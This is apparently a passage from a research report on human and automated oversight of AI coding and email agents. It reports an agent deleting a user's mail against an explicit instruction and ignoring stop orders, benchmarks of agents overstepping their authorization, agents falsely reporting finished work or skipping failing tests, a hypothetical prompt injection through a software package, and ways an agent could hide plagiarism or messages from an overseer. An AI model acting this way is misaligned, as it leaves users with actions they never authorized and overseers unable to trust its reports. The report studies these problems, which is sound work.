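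Outside evidence on the classifier is mixed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested an earlier version with deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. Apollo Research, a safety company that Anthropic worked with, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. The classifier missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hostile content succeeded with auto mode on. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with auto mode off and no other safeguards, so this test shows little about what the classifier adds.

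In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts Anthropic's main point, writing that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on hostile content. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent that, before running the tests, it should fetch some files with a tool that secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and would prefer to keep dangerous data and tools out of the agent's reach.

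### Do experienced users oversee better?

People might become better overseers with practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops.

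Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight when they stop approving each action, since they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic says their higher interruption rate may reflect "active monitoring" by people with better instincts about when to intervene. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, likewise says the data is more nuanced than a claim that nobody reviews anything would suggest.

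Interruptions could have risen without any improvement in users' instincts, however, because someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If the share of sessions without approvals rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though users are no more watchful in either kind of session. Anthropic itself suggests that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

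Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also commonly interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These interruptions may keep the work on course, but most are not attempts to stop something dangerous.

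Interviews with experienced developers also count against the idea of active monitoring. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 developers in mid-2025. Few watched the agent as it worked, and those who did mostly glanced at its logs. The developers relied on instructions and joint planning beforehand and on reviewing the code afterwards. Their tasks were often small enough for this to be reasonable. But reviewing code afterwards won't undo a command that has already deleted a database, and the developers said code they hadn't written was harder to check. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so practice elsewhere may differ.

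*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, late 2026) tests more directly whether people who grant more autonomy make up for it in other ways, with a larger survey, of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the others (67%).

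Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The survey relies on self-reports, and its associations don't show causes. People who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve actions more casually, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

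Experienced users may well be better at keeping an agent on task, since they notice more often when it has misunderstood them, but there is little evidence that they are better at catching harmful actions. When developers in Wu and colleagues' survey explained why they intervened, 65% mentioned a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer, but a habit of correcting misunderstandings is not evidence that a person would notice a dangerous command.

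### Bainbridge's ironies

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar difficulty in industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to people, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators then lose practice at the work, but they have to step in precisely when something unusual has happened. Watching is also tiring. Bainbridge argued that operators of automated plants therefore need more training than before.

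Manual prompts and auto mode each raise this problem. A developer who has typed commands for years may recognise a dangerous one at once, while someone who has mostly approved them may not. In auto mode, a developer sees far fewer commands. Claude Code prompts her after the agent's actions have been repeatedly blocked, and she then has to catch up on what it was trying to do.

People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A command that an agent submits for permission is a suggestion, so automation bias could help explain why Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even before they had much time to tire. The testers may also have wanted to finish the task, or not understood the command. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some participants that a human colleague had proposed the same command.

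### Rebuilding oversight around people

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on Bainbridge in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reviewing an agent takes attention, knowledge of the work, awareness of what the agent has already done and a willingness to disagree with it, and they argue that using AI systems weakens these capacities. Meanwhile, agent developers measure speed and task success, and leave users to review more material than they can read.

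They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could reward output that is easy to skim, and careful review would become even rarer.

Mitchell and colleagues propose designing agents and workplaces around the overseer's needs. At an important decision, the software could ask her to record her own view before showing the agent's proposal, or ask what assumption her approval rests on. It could group related actions so that she reviews them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them practise the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for sheer output. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, essentially as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in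 this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while a long plan is under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong, and that reading them takes the same attention that using agents wears down.

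Their evidence for lasting damage is weaker than for the immediate problem. They cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, and developers' own reports of losing focus. Anthropic's experiment supports their claim about fatigue, but it only measured a decline within single sessions. A break might reverse that decline, whereas lost skill would take longer to recover.

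### Replacing most approvals

The same human weaknesses are the argument for automated review. The classifier caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did, and it did not get worse as sessions went on. It also lets the agent work for hours without waiting for approval. Anthropic argues against rules requiring people to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers to focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

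The two positions overlap. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include automated checks, but only to supplement human review and only for matters that need no judgement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. They disagree mainly about the cases in between, such as whether a vague request to tidy up covers deleting a shared folder. Deciding this requires judgement about what the user meant, and a classifier that misreads the request could approve an action the agent isn't authorized to take.

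There is some evidence that better prompts would help people make such decisions. Hossain and colleagues compared four designs, with 20 people using each.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
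| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate is compatible with no difference. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. At 100 prompts a day, this design would also increase the time a developer spends on decisions from 27 minutes to about 55, so it is practical only for a small share of actions.

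An automated check could pick out that share. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's earlier tests. It would flag about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 of the harmless ones. If Claude Code showed these 48 to the user instead of blocking them, one prompt in six would concern a real danger, compared with one in 1,000 if she reviewed everything. She would also have time to review each one properly. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) supports this approach. Under its assumptions about fatigue, showing fewer prompts helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

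People don't necessarily use that time well, though. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions on its own and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose "ask me", then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since a user may welcome a call to the airport that she didn't request. But even an automated check that finds every questionable action can't protect a user who then approves them. Auto mode avoids this problem by blocking actions without asking her first, but it sometimes blocks something she wanted.

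An AI reviewer can also be given better information. *Shall We Approve?* proposes running each command in an isolated copy of the project, then giving the reviewer a short report of what the command did before deciding whether to keep the result. In tests where the harm was hidden inside a tool, this method let harm through in 7.8% of tasks, compared with 35.3% for the best of six existing systems, which included auto mode. The same report could also help a person by showing that "make clean" had deleted the source code.

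### What would decide between them

To settle the matter, researchers outside Anthropic would have developers work on their own projects for months, with harmless test commands planted as rarely as real dangers occur. They would randomly assign the developers to ordinary prompts, automated review alone, or automated review with well-designed prompts for doubtful cases. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends, they would measure how many problems people detect, how well they intervene, how much time and effort this takes, and how fully they recover from mistakes. They would also have to count the useful actions each arrangement blocks. Testing the developers without AI before and after the experiment would show whether their skills had declined, which is the claim by Mitchell and colleagues that most needs evidence.

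The most informative figure would be how often people catch what the classifier misses. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, or about one in twenty. If better prompts and working conditions had raised that rate to one in two, people and the classifier together would have stopped 94.5% of the dangerous commands instead of 89.6%. That would be a strong reason to keep people involved in the doubtful cases. If the rate stayed near one in twenty, the prompts would take up developers' time and stop very little.

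## The inbox agent that deleted mail it was told only to review

A user can also tell an agent in ordinary words to wait for approval, instead of relying on prompts built into the software. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, did this in February 2026. The agent began deleting her email anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone.

### What happened to Yue's inbox

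The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions by chat. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and had spent weeks trying it on a small "toy" inbox. According to the Tom's Hardware article *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her accounts when she asked it to check her personal inbox too. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots.

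The agent did not wait. The screenshots show it preparing to trash every inbox message from before 15 February that was not on a keep list, and then to keep looping until no old messages remained. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, so she ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and shut down all the processes there.

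Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," it replied, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It said it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails without showing her a plan, and had saved a new rule in its memory to get her explicit approval before acting. Goldman (2026), however, reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted the whole inbox. Email programs usually keep trashed messages for a while, and Yue may have been able to recover most of hers.

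The story is based on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real, though Yue, a safety researcher, had little obvious reason to invent something she called a "rookie mistake".

Yue blamed a process called compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a conversation approaches that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones intact. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, and each email uses 500. A test inbox of 100 messages would fill a quarter of the window, but 1,000 messages would need two and a half windows. Yue believes that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait.

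This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the agent didn't stop when Yue told it to. Compaction keeps recent messages, so it should not have removed orders she had sent a minute earlier. Those orders may have been waiting in a queue while the agent finished what it was doing. The agent said it remembered the original instruction, but Yue had just repeated that instruction in her question, so the agent could have given the same answer whether it had lost the instruction or had kept it and ignored it.

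Sending "stop" by itself would have halted the OpenClaw agent, but Yue never did. The chat accepted requests in almost any wording, but emergency stops only in certain fixed wordings. Version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list (OpenClaw, 2026), so at least two of her three orders would now work.

### What weeks of good behaviour showed

Yue said she had become overconfident because the routine had worked on the toy inbox for weeks. The trial did give her reason to think that the agent could make sensible suggestions about mail and wait for her answer, as long as the whole conversation fitted in its context window. But if the toy inbox never triggered compaction, she had no evidence about how the agent would behave once compaction happened.

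Suppose she had done 100 trial runs without a failure. An agent that failed in 3% of runs would do that only about 5% of the time, so she could be fairly sure that the failure rate on small inboxes was below 3%. But she would have had no runs on large inboxes, where the rate could have been anything. Another month without failures on the toy inbox would have lowered the 3% bound for small inboxes only.

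Knowing how the agent worked would have helped Yue more than a longer trial. Lee and See's advice to base trust on process as well as performance applies here, because anyone who knew about compaction could have predicted that an instruction given once in a chat might disappear. Yue could have filled the test inbox with as much mail as the real one and practised stopping the agent from her phone. She could also have put her rule in the agent's memory file, whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware. That would have kept the rule available to the agent without guaranteeing that the agent followed it, and the same is true of the rule the agent saved after the incident.

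### Authorization scope

Yue's agent had the technical ability to delete her mail but not her permission. With ordinary software, ability and permission usually coincide. If an administrator gives a program read-only access to a mailbox, the program can't delete messages, even if someone asks it to. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that AI agents instead receive most of their authority through natural language, which is ambiguous and depends on context.

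One of their test tasks shows how small the ambiguity can be. A user asks an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sends the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the request, while an AI model reviewing the same run thought the extra details were harmless context. They agreed on what had been sent but not on what a request for "dates" covers. The office manager's request to clear her old mail leaves far more room for disagreement.

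Yue's instruction was clear, but she gave it in a form that the software could lose. Read-only access would have survived compaction, because the mail service would have enforced it regardless of what was in the model's context window. It would also have stopped the agent from deleting anything after she approved its suggestions, unless she changed the setting. Exact permissions are less useful when a limit depends on meaning, as when a user wants an agent to delete newsletters except those she might want to read again.

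Researchers borrow the idea of delegation from the law. Zhang and colleagues quote the American Law Institute, which defines agency as a relationship in which a person agrees that another shall act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other consents. Yue's agent arguably acted on her behalf throughout, since she wanted a tidier inbox, but it was not subject to her control when it ignored her condition or her orders to stop. The analogy is imperfect because software does not consent as a human agent does, and whether agency law should decide who pays for the damage is a separate question. But the analogy lets researchers ask whether an agent overstepped without first asking whether anyone suffered a loss.

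### Measuring how often agents overstep

A single incident can't show how common overstepping is. Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its user's instructions, and built a test called AuthorizationBench from them. For each case they specified the instruction, what counted as completing the task, and which actions exceeded the user's authorization. In one case, a user wants to know why some code won't compile and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account.

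The researchers turned the 44 cases into working tasks in a simulated environment, then created variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. In each task, the forbidden action was technically possible, but the agent could finish without it. An AI model played the user and replied only when the agent contacted it. Four models attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort with each of three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its context), for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

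Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, both at high effort and with OpenAI's harness. Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so completion did not indicate that they had stayed within bounds.

| Runs compared | Share that overstepped |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
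| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Pressure from a malicious instruction | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressure, in matched tasks | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not | 21.6% |

The overall difference between low and high effort is tiny, but individual models changed in opposite directions. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Thinking longer may help one model notice a limit and another find extra things to do.

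The malicious instructions appeared in other people's material that the agent came across during the task, such as a forged approval. Ordinary pressures included vague requests, urgent items next to the one the user had asked about, and permitted methods that took more steps than forbidden ones. Zhang and colleagues also included collections of material so large that an agent may lose an early detail about its limits. Yue gave much the same explanation for her own case. Agents may cope better with malicious instructions because developers train them to resist attacks. A defence against attackers would not have helped Yue, because her agent overstepped without an attacker's involvement.

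Zhang and colleagues derived every task from a case in which an agent had overstepped, and each task contains some pressure to do so again. These figures therefore don't show that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks, although the researchers write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorized. If one everyday task in 20 contained such a pressure, and agents overstepped in a fifth of those and none of the others, the everyday rate would be about 1%. The benchmark could also miss some violations, because it counts only actions the researchers specified in advance and limits each run to five minutes.

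The result about consulting the user is encouraging but is only a correlation. It remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. However, the agents themselves decided when to ask, and a task with an obvious limit might both prompt a question and be easier to do properly. That could explain the correlation even if asking didn't help.

The agent asked the user a question in 313 of the runs where it overstepped, but in 214 of these it asked only after first overstepping, when the answer could no longer prevent it. The 14.0% may therefore understate how much a timely question helps. But an agent that never oversteps has the whole run to ask a question, which makes asking look more effective than it is. An experiment could settle how much asking helps by requiring a random half of agents to ask before certain actions. It would also need human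 users, because the simulated user reliably refused forbidden actions, unlike the people who answered Claude Code's permission prompts.

### Authorization drift

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, define an agent's boundary more generally as the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of its task and the time during which it may act. Suppose the office manager asks an agent to archive last month's newsletters. The agent would cross the data boundary by reading her private letters, the tool boundary by sending mail, the scope boundary by cancelling her subscriptions and the time boundary by carrying on next month. Cao and colleagues call it authorization drift when an agent crosses any of these boundaries in pursuit of the user's goal, without anyone instructing it to.

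Their benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting way to overstep. In one example, a user wants a summary of a quarterly financial report for the marketing team. Two models both send the summary, but one reads only the report, while the other also opens confidential board minutes and includes the budget plans it finds there.

| | AuthorizationBench | Authorization Drift Benchmark |
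|---|---|---|
| Source of the limits | Documented cases of overstepping | Professional norms and the rules of the setting |
| Malicious instructions | In 118 of 286 tasks | None |
| Models | 4 | 13 |
| Runs | 6,864 | 25,207 |
| Rate of overstepping | 10.5–26.6%, by configuration | 2.9–60.5%, by model, with a minimal harness |

The most capable models drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Gathering too much data was the most common form of drift for every model, usually early in a run. The higher rates don't show that these models would do worse on AuthorizationBench, because this benchmark counts an agent as drifting if it reads even one unnecessary record. Cao and colleagues also selected tasks that tempted agents to drift. Their automatic check accepted a task only if agents drifted in at least two of eight trial runs, and people reviewed tasks that repeatedly failed the check. They call the benchmark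 a stress test and don't present it as an estimate of how common drift is in ordinary use.

Most of the drift was avoidable, since at least one run completed the task without drifting in 86.18% of the tasks analysed. However, when a human auditor checked 20 tasks, only 12 passed every check. The auditor found fault with the permitted route in six and the success criteria in six. The benchmark also provides little evidence about explicit orders like Yue's, because the auditor counted an instruction as natural only if it contained no explicit prohibition.

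Across the 13 models Cao and colleagues tested, more capable models tended to drift more, but in AuthorizationBench, models that completed more tasks did not overstep more. The findings are compatible, since the 13 included some weak models that rarely overstepped because they got little done. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, drifted in only 2.9% of runs but completed just 27%. Among models that can do the work, ability is a poor predictor of how often they drift. Two Qwen models each completed about 92% of runs, but one drifted in 43% and the other in 61%.

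Slowing the agent down with a separate planning stage was a poor remedy. It cut the second Qwen model's drift from 61% to 8%, but in the runs that stayed within bounds, its success rate fell from 94% to 23%.

Both benchmarks also suggest that overstepping depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times in each configuration, and agents overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs. If every run had an independent 19% chance of overstepping, that figure would be about 47%, so the violations must be concentrated in particular pairs. Similarly, when one of Cao and colleagues' three most drift-prone models drifted on a task at least once, it drifted in roughly 83% to 86% of its runs on that task. Even a long clean record on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about how an agent will behave on another.

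### Delegation regret

People may object to what an agent did even when they like the result. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. They asked 20 computer science undergraduates to use OpenClaw for five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. The students rated each task on several scales from 1 to 5.

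The students wanted the agent to seek approval first most strongly in the email task, with an average rating of 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. They also trusted the agent least in that task, with an average rating of 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without a preview or confirmation. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the students felt the least need for approval there, probably because the agent only reported what it had found and left the submission to them. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people are most protective of irreversible actions that others can see. They acknowledge that the email task differed from the others in several ways, so the study can't isolate the cause.

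The email is a doubtful example of overstepping, though, because the task was to have the agent draft and send it. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email but still thought "there should exist a guardrail" to make it wait for a review. The agent had done what the student asked, but the student wanted another chance to decide after seeing the text. The email also received the lowest success rating, 3.70, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been about the quality of the work.

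The schedule task is a better example. The students liked the result, rating its success 4.30 on average. Eight of the 20 still expressed surprise that the agent had saved a file in their folder without telling them, and some objected to it.

The study is small, and every student did the tasks in the same order. The students also knew the email would go to a test account, so they may have reacted more mildly than they would have with a real professor. Fifteen of them asked for better previews before the agent acts.

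### Harmless overstepping and useful initiative

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent fails when it oversteps its instructions, even if it does no harm. They imagine a user called Emily who asks an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Emily checks at once and finds that it deleted only promotions. They still count this as a failure because the agent made a decision that was hers to make and gave her less reason to trust it.

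Emily shouldn't trust the agent more just because it picked the right messages, since being good at sorting mail is different from respecting limits. Suppose she initially thought there was an 80% chance that the agent always respects her limits, a 10% chance that it ignores them only when this is harmless, and a 10% chance that it ignores them whether or not this does harm. The deleted promotions rule out the first possibility and fit the other two equally well, so she should raise the probability of the third from 10% to 50%.

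AuthorizationBench gives some support to this worry, because the models' overstepping was apparently not limited to harmless actions. In 91 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, and the difference was not statistically significant. Emily's caution also used up some of the time the agent was supposed to save her, because she had to search her mailbox for mistakes.

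But an agent without initiative is of little use. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer of the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that he asked an agent to get his clothes to the dry cleaner. The agent emailed the cleaner, agreed a pickup time, watched a doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and let him know. Breeanna Whitehead, who runs an AI consultancy, told Goldman that people who micromanage every output "wonder why AI feels like more work instead of less".

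Greenstein's agent, however, did not clearly overstep. He asked for a result and left the method open, so emailing the cleaner was part of the job. Whether it should have used the doorbell camera is less clear and depends on why he had given it access. But Yue had explicitly kept the decision to delete for herself. Her agent was free to take initiative in its suggestions, for example by grouping similar messages or spotting newsletters she never opened.

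The case for initiative is stronger when the user has not stated a limit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a reaction to its user's own proposed code change without permission. Few users would mind, and asking about every such detail would lead to approval fatigue. In one of Cao and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to make a follow-up message suit the team's "usual communication style". Reading a few of the team's earlier messages would be a sensible way to learn that style, though the user never mentioned them.

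When a principal hasn't stated her limits, an agent can only estimate whether she would agree to an action if asked. Under Horvitz's threshold for acting without asking, acting is easiest to justify when she will notice a wrong guess and can reverse it.

When the principal has set an explicit limit, the agent has much less to estimate, because she has already said what she wants. Even an emergency rarely justifies overriding the limit while she can be reached. For example, if an agent that isn't allowed to send mail notices a payment about to go to a fraudster, it can tell her immediately and let her decide.

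## What agents report about their own work

An agent that respects its limits still has to tell its principal what it did. When the office manager comes back from her meeting, the agent's report may be the only account of the past hour she reads. If the report is wrong, she will be mistaken about the state of her inbox, and the wording may give her no reason to doubt the report.

### What users complain about

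Mittal, Neville and colleagues at Microsoft and Georgia Tech collected 163,487 posts for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. The posts date from January 2025 to June 2026. The researchers looked for delegation failures, cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, and left out complaints that a model wasn't good enough. They drafted a list of failures by hand, used a language model to find kinds they had missed, and then had the model classify every post. It found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups.

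| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent keeps running after it has stopped making progress |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | It departs from the plan its user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports actions it never took |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | It does work outside the task |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than the evidence allows |
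| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It passes a check without doing what the user wanted |

Misrepresentation covers any mismatch between an agent's report and the facts, whether or not it involves anything like deceit. The most common kind, a false account of what the agent did, made up 10.3% of all failures. One agent reported that it had updated a set of 15 files, but its user found one unchanged. Agents also misstated the condition of the system they were working in, cited sources that did not support their claims, and misdescribed their own tools. One told its user that it could not send email, although it had a Gmail connection.

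A false report can cause more work than the task itself. Mittal and colleagues had a language model write short scenarios based on the Reddit posts. In one, an agent announces that it has created a document and updated three others, but the new document is empty and the other three are unchanged. The user redoes the work by hand and then has to check every other success message from that session.

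A report can also be literally true and still mislead. When one user asked an agent to make some failing tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped. It could then have accurately reported that no tests were failing.

### Serious failures that are hard to notice

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 people who often delegate to agents. Each read scenarios for five of the 23 categories and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants generally thought the more serious categories were harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. The failures they thought both serious and hard to catch included giving false accounts of completed work, bypassing security controls, and taking consequential actions without asking.

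This correlation may arise partly because users can often repair a failure they see at once before it does much harm. Participants may also have judged some failures serious because they would be hard to notice. Experience may have contributed too. People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 of a point less serious, and easier to notice, than people who only thought it plausible, which would make common failures look both milder and more visible. But this effect is too small to explain most of the pattern. If 80% of raters had experienced one failure and 10% another, it would separate the two failures' average severity ratings by only about 0.4 of a point, whereas average severity was 1.83 for an agent wrongly describing its tools and 4.24 for bypassing security.

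These are ratings of how noticeable a failure would be, and nobody tested whether the participants would have noticed it. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters.

The Reddit posts are a poor guide to how often each failure happens. People post about what annoys or surprises them, and most of these communities are about coding or running models on one's own computer. The classifier was accurate when it flagged a failure but missed about a third of those that human annotators found. More basically, users can't complain about failures they never notice. Suppose agents get stuck in a loop 100 times and falsely report finished work 300 times, and users notice 90% of the loops but only 10% of the false reports. If users posted about every failure they noticed, there would be 90 posts about loops and 30 about false reports, although false reports were three times as common.

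People's memories of delegation failures are not much more reliable. Before showing participants any scenarios, Mittal and colleagues asked them to recall a failure they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 categories. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, yet 13 of the 16 people who later rated that category said they had experienced it. How often people recalled a type of failure and how often it appeared on Reddit both had almost no correlation with how many people recognised it from a scenario.

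Scenarios help people remember failures, but they can't reveal a failure that a person never discovered. Only one of 14 raters reported an agent exposing private information. Such exposures may be rare, or they may usually happen where users can't see them.

### Leaving out obstacles

A report can also mislead by omission. Suppose the office manager's agent could not open two of the forty messages and reports only that it has finished. This is harder to catch than a false statement because the report contains no claim about the two messages for her to check, so she has to think to ask whether the agent opened them all.

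She could tell the agent beforehand to mention any obstacle that blocked its work. This would help only if the agent followed the instruction, and it would not cover kinds of omission she hadn't thought of, such as messages that the agent opened but barely read.

### The informed oversight problem

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their actions, and inaccurate scores can teach a system to do the wrong thing. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described one cause of inaccurate scores, which he called the informed oversight problem. An overseer who doesn't know what the agent knows about an action may score it highly even when it is bad.

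jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the problem more formally. Let U(y) be how good an action y really is, and B(y) the score that the overseer gives it. The agent learns to maximise B(y), and the overseer hopes that this will also maximise U(y). It will do so if the agent has no way to predict where the score will be wrong. Random errors in scoring do little harm, because the agent can't exploit them. The trouble comes from errors that the agent can foresee.

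*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example, plagiarism. It imagines an AI system that learns to write novels from a collection of existing ones, while a person judges the results. The system could copy a novel and reword it enough that a text search would not find the original.

Some invented numbers show what training would reward. Suppose the collection holds a million books and the overseer has time to compare a new story with 1,000 of them. An original story would score 6 out of 10. A disguised copy would score 9, or 0 if the overseer happens to open the book it came from. The average score for copying is

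0.999 × 9 + 0.001 × 0 ≈ 8.99

so training favours copying. An overseer who worked ten times as fast would check 10,000 books, and copying would still average 8.91. Originality would pay better only if the overseer could check more than a third of the collection.

The overseer in this example may be a much better writer and critic than the agent, but that doesn't help it find the book the agent copied from. The agent knows which book it was only because it did the copying. Taylor and colleagues make the same point with pictures of cats. An agent could hide an encrypted message in tiny variations of colour that ought to be random. Without the recipient's private key, even a more intelligent overseer has no effective way to tell this picture from one without a message. It would have to give both the same score, as jessicat notes, and so could not reward the agent for leaving the message out.

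In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes making the penalty for cheating so large that even a small chance of detection deters it. With a penalty of 10,000 points, copying in the example above would average about −1. This works only if the agent correctly understands the odds and the detection method has some chance of catching each kind of cheating. The penalty can also punish honest work. If an original essay on Shakespeare had a 20% chance of resembling some book in the collection by accident, the same penalty would lower its average score by 2 points, and the agent might write about an obscure blog post instead. Saunders acknowledges this problem and adds that when an agent is unsure whether an action is forbidden, the penalty encourages it to prefer actions that would be harder to detect.

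jessicat discusses letting the overseer see the agent's thinking as well as its action. The overseer could then use everything the agent knew, but would have to understand how the agent works internally.

Christiano suggested that the agent produce a report along with its action. For a story, the report might list the works that the story draws on, so the overseer would have to check only those for copying. According to *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the open question is whether training can produce such a report. An agent that wants a high score for its story has a reason to leave out any book it copied, so training would have to reward informative reports even when they lower the action's score.

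Taylor and colleagues add that nobody knows in general what the report should contain. A list of books would expose plagiarism, but not a hidden message or another offence that the overseer hadn't considered. Instructions that tell an agent to mention obstacles have the same limit.

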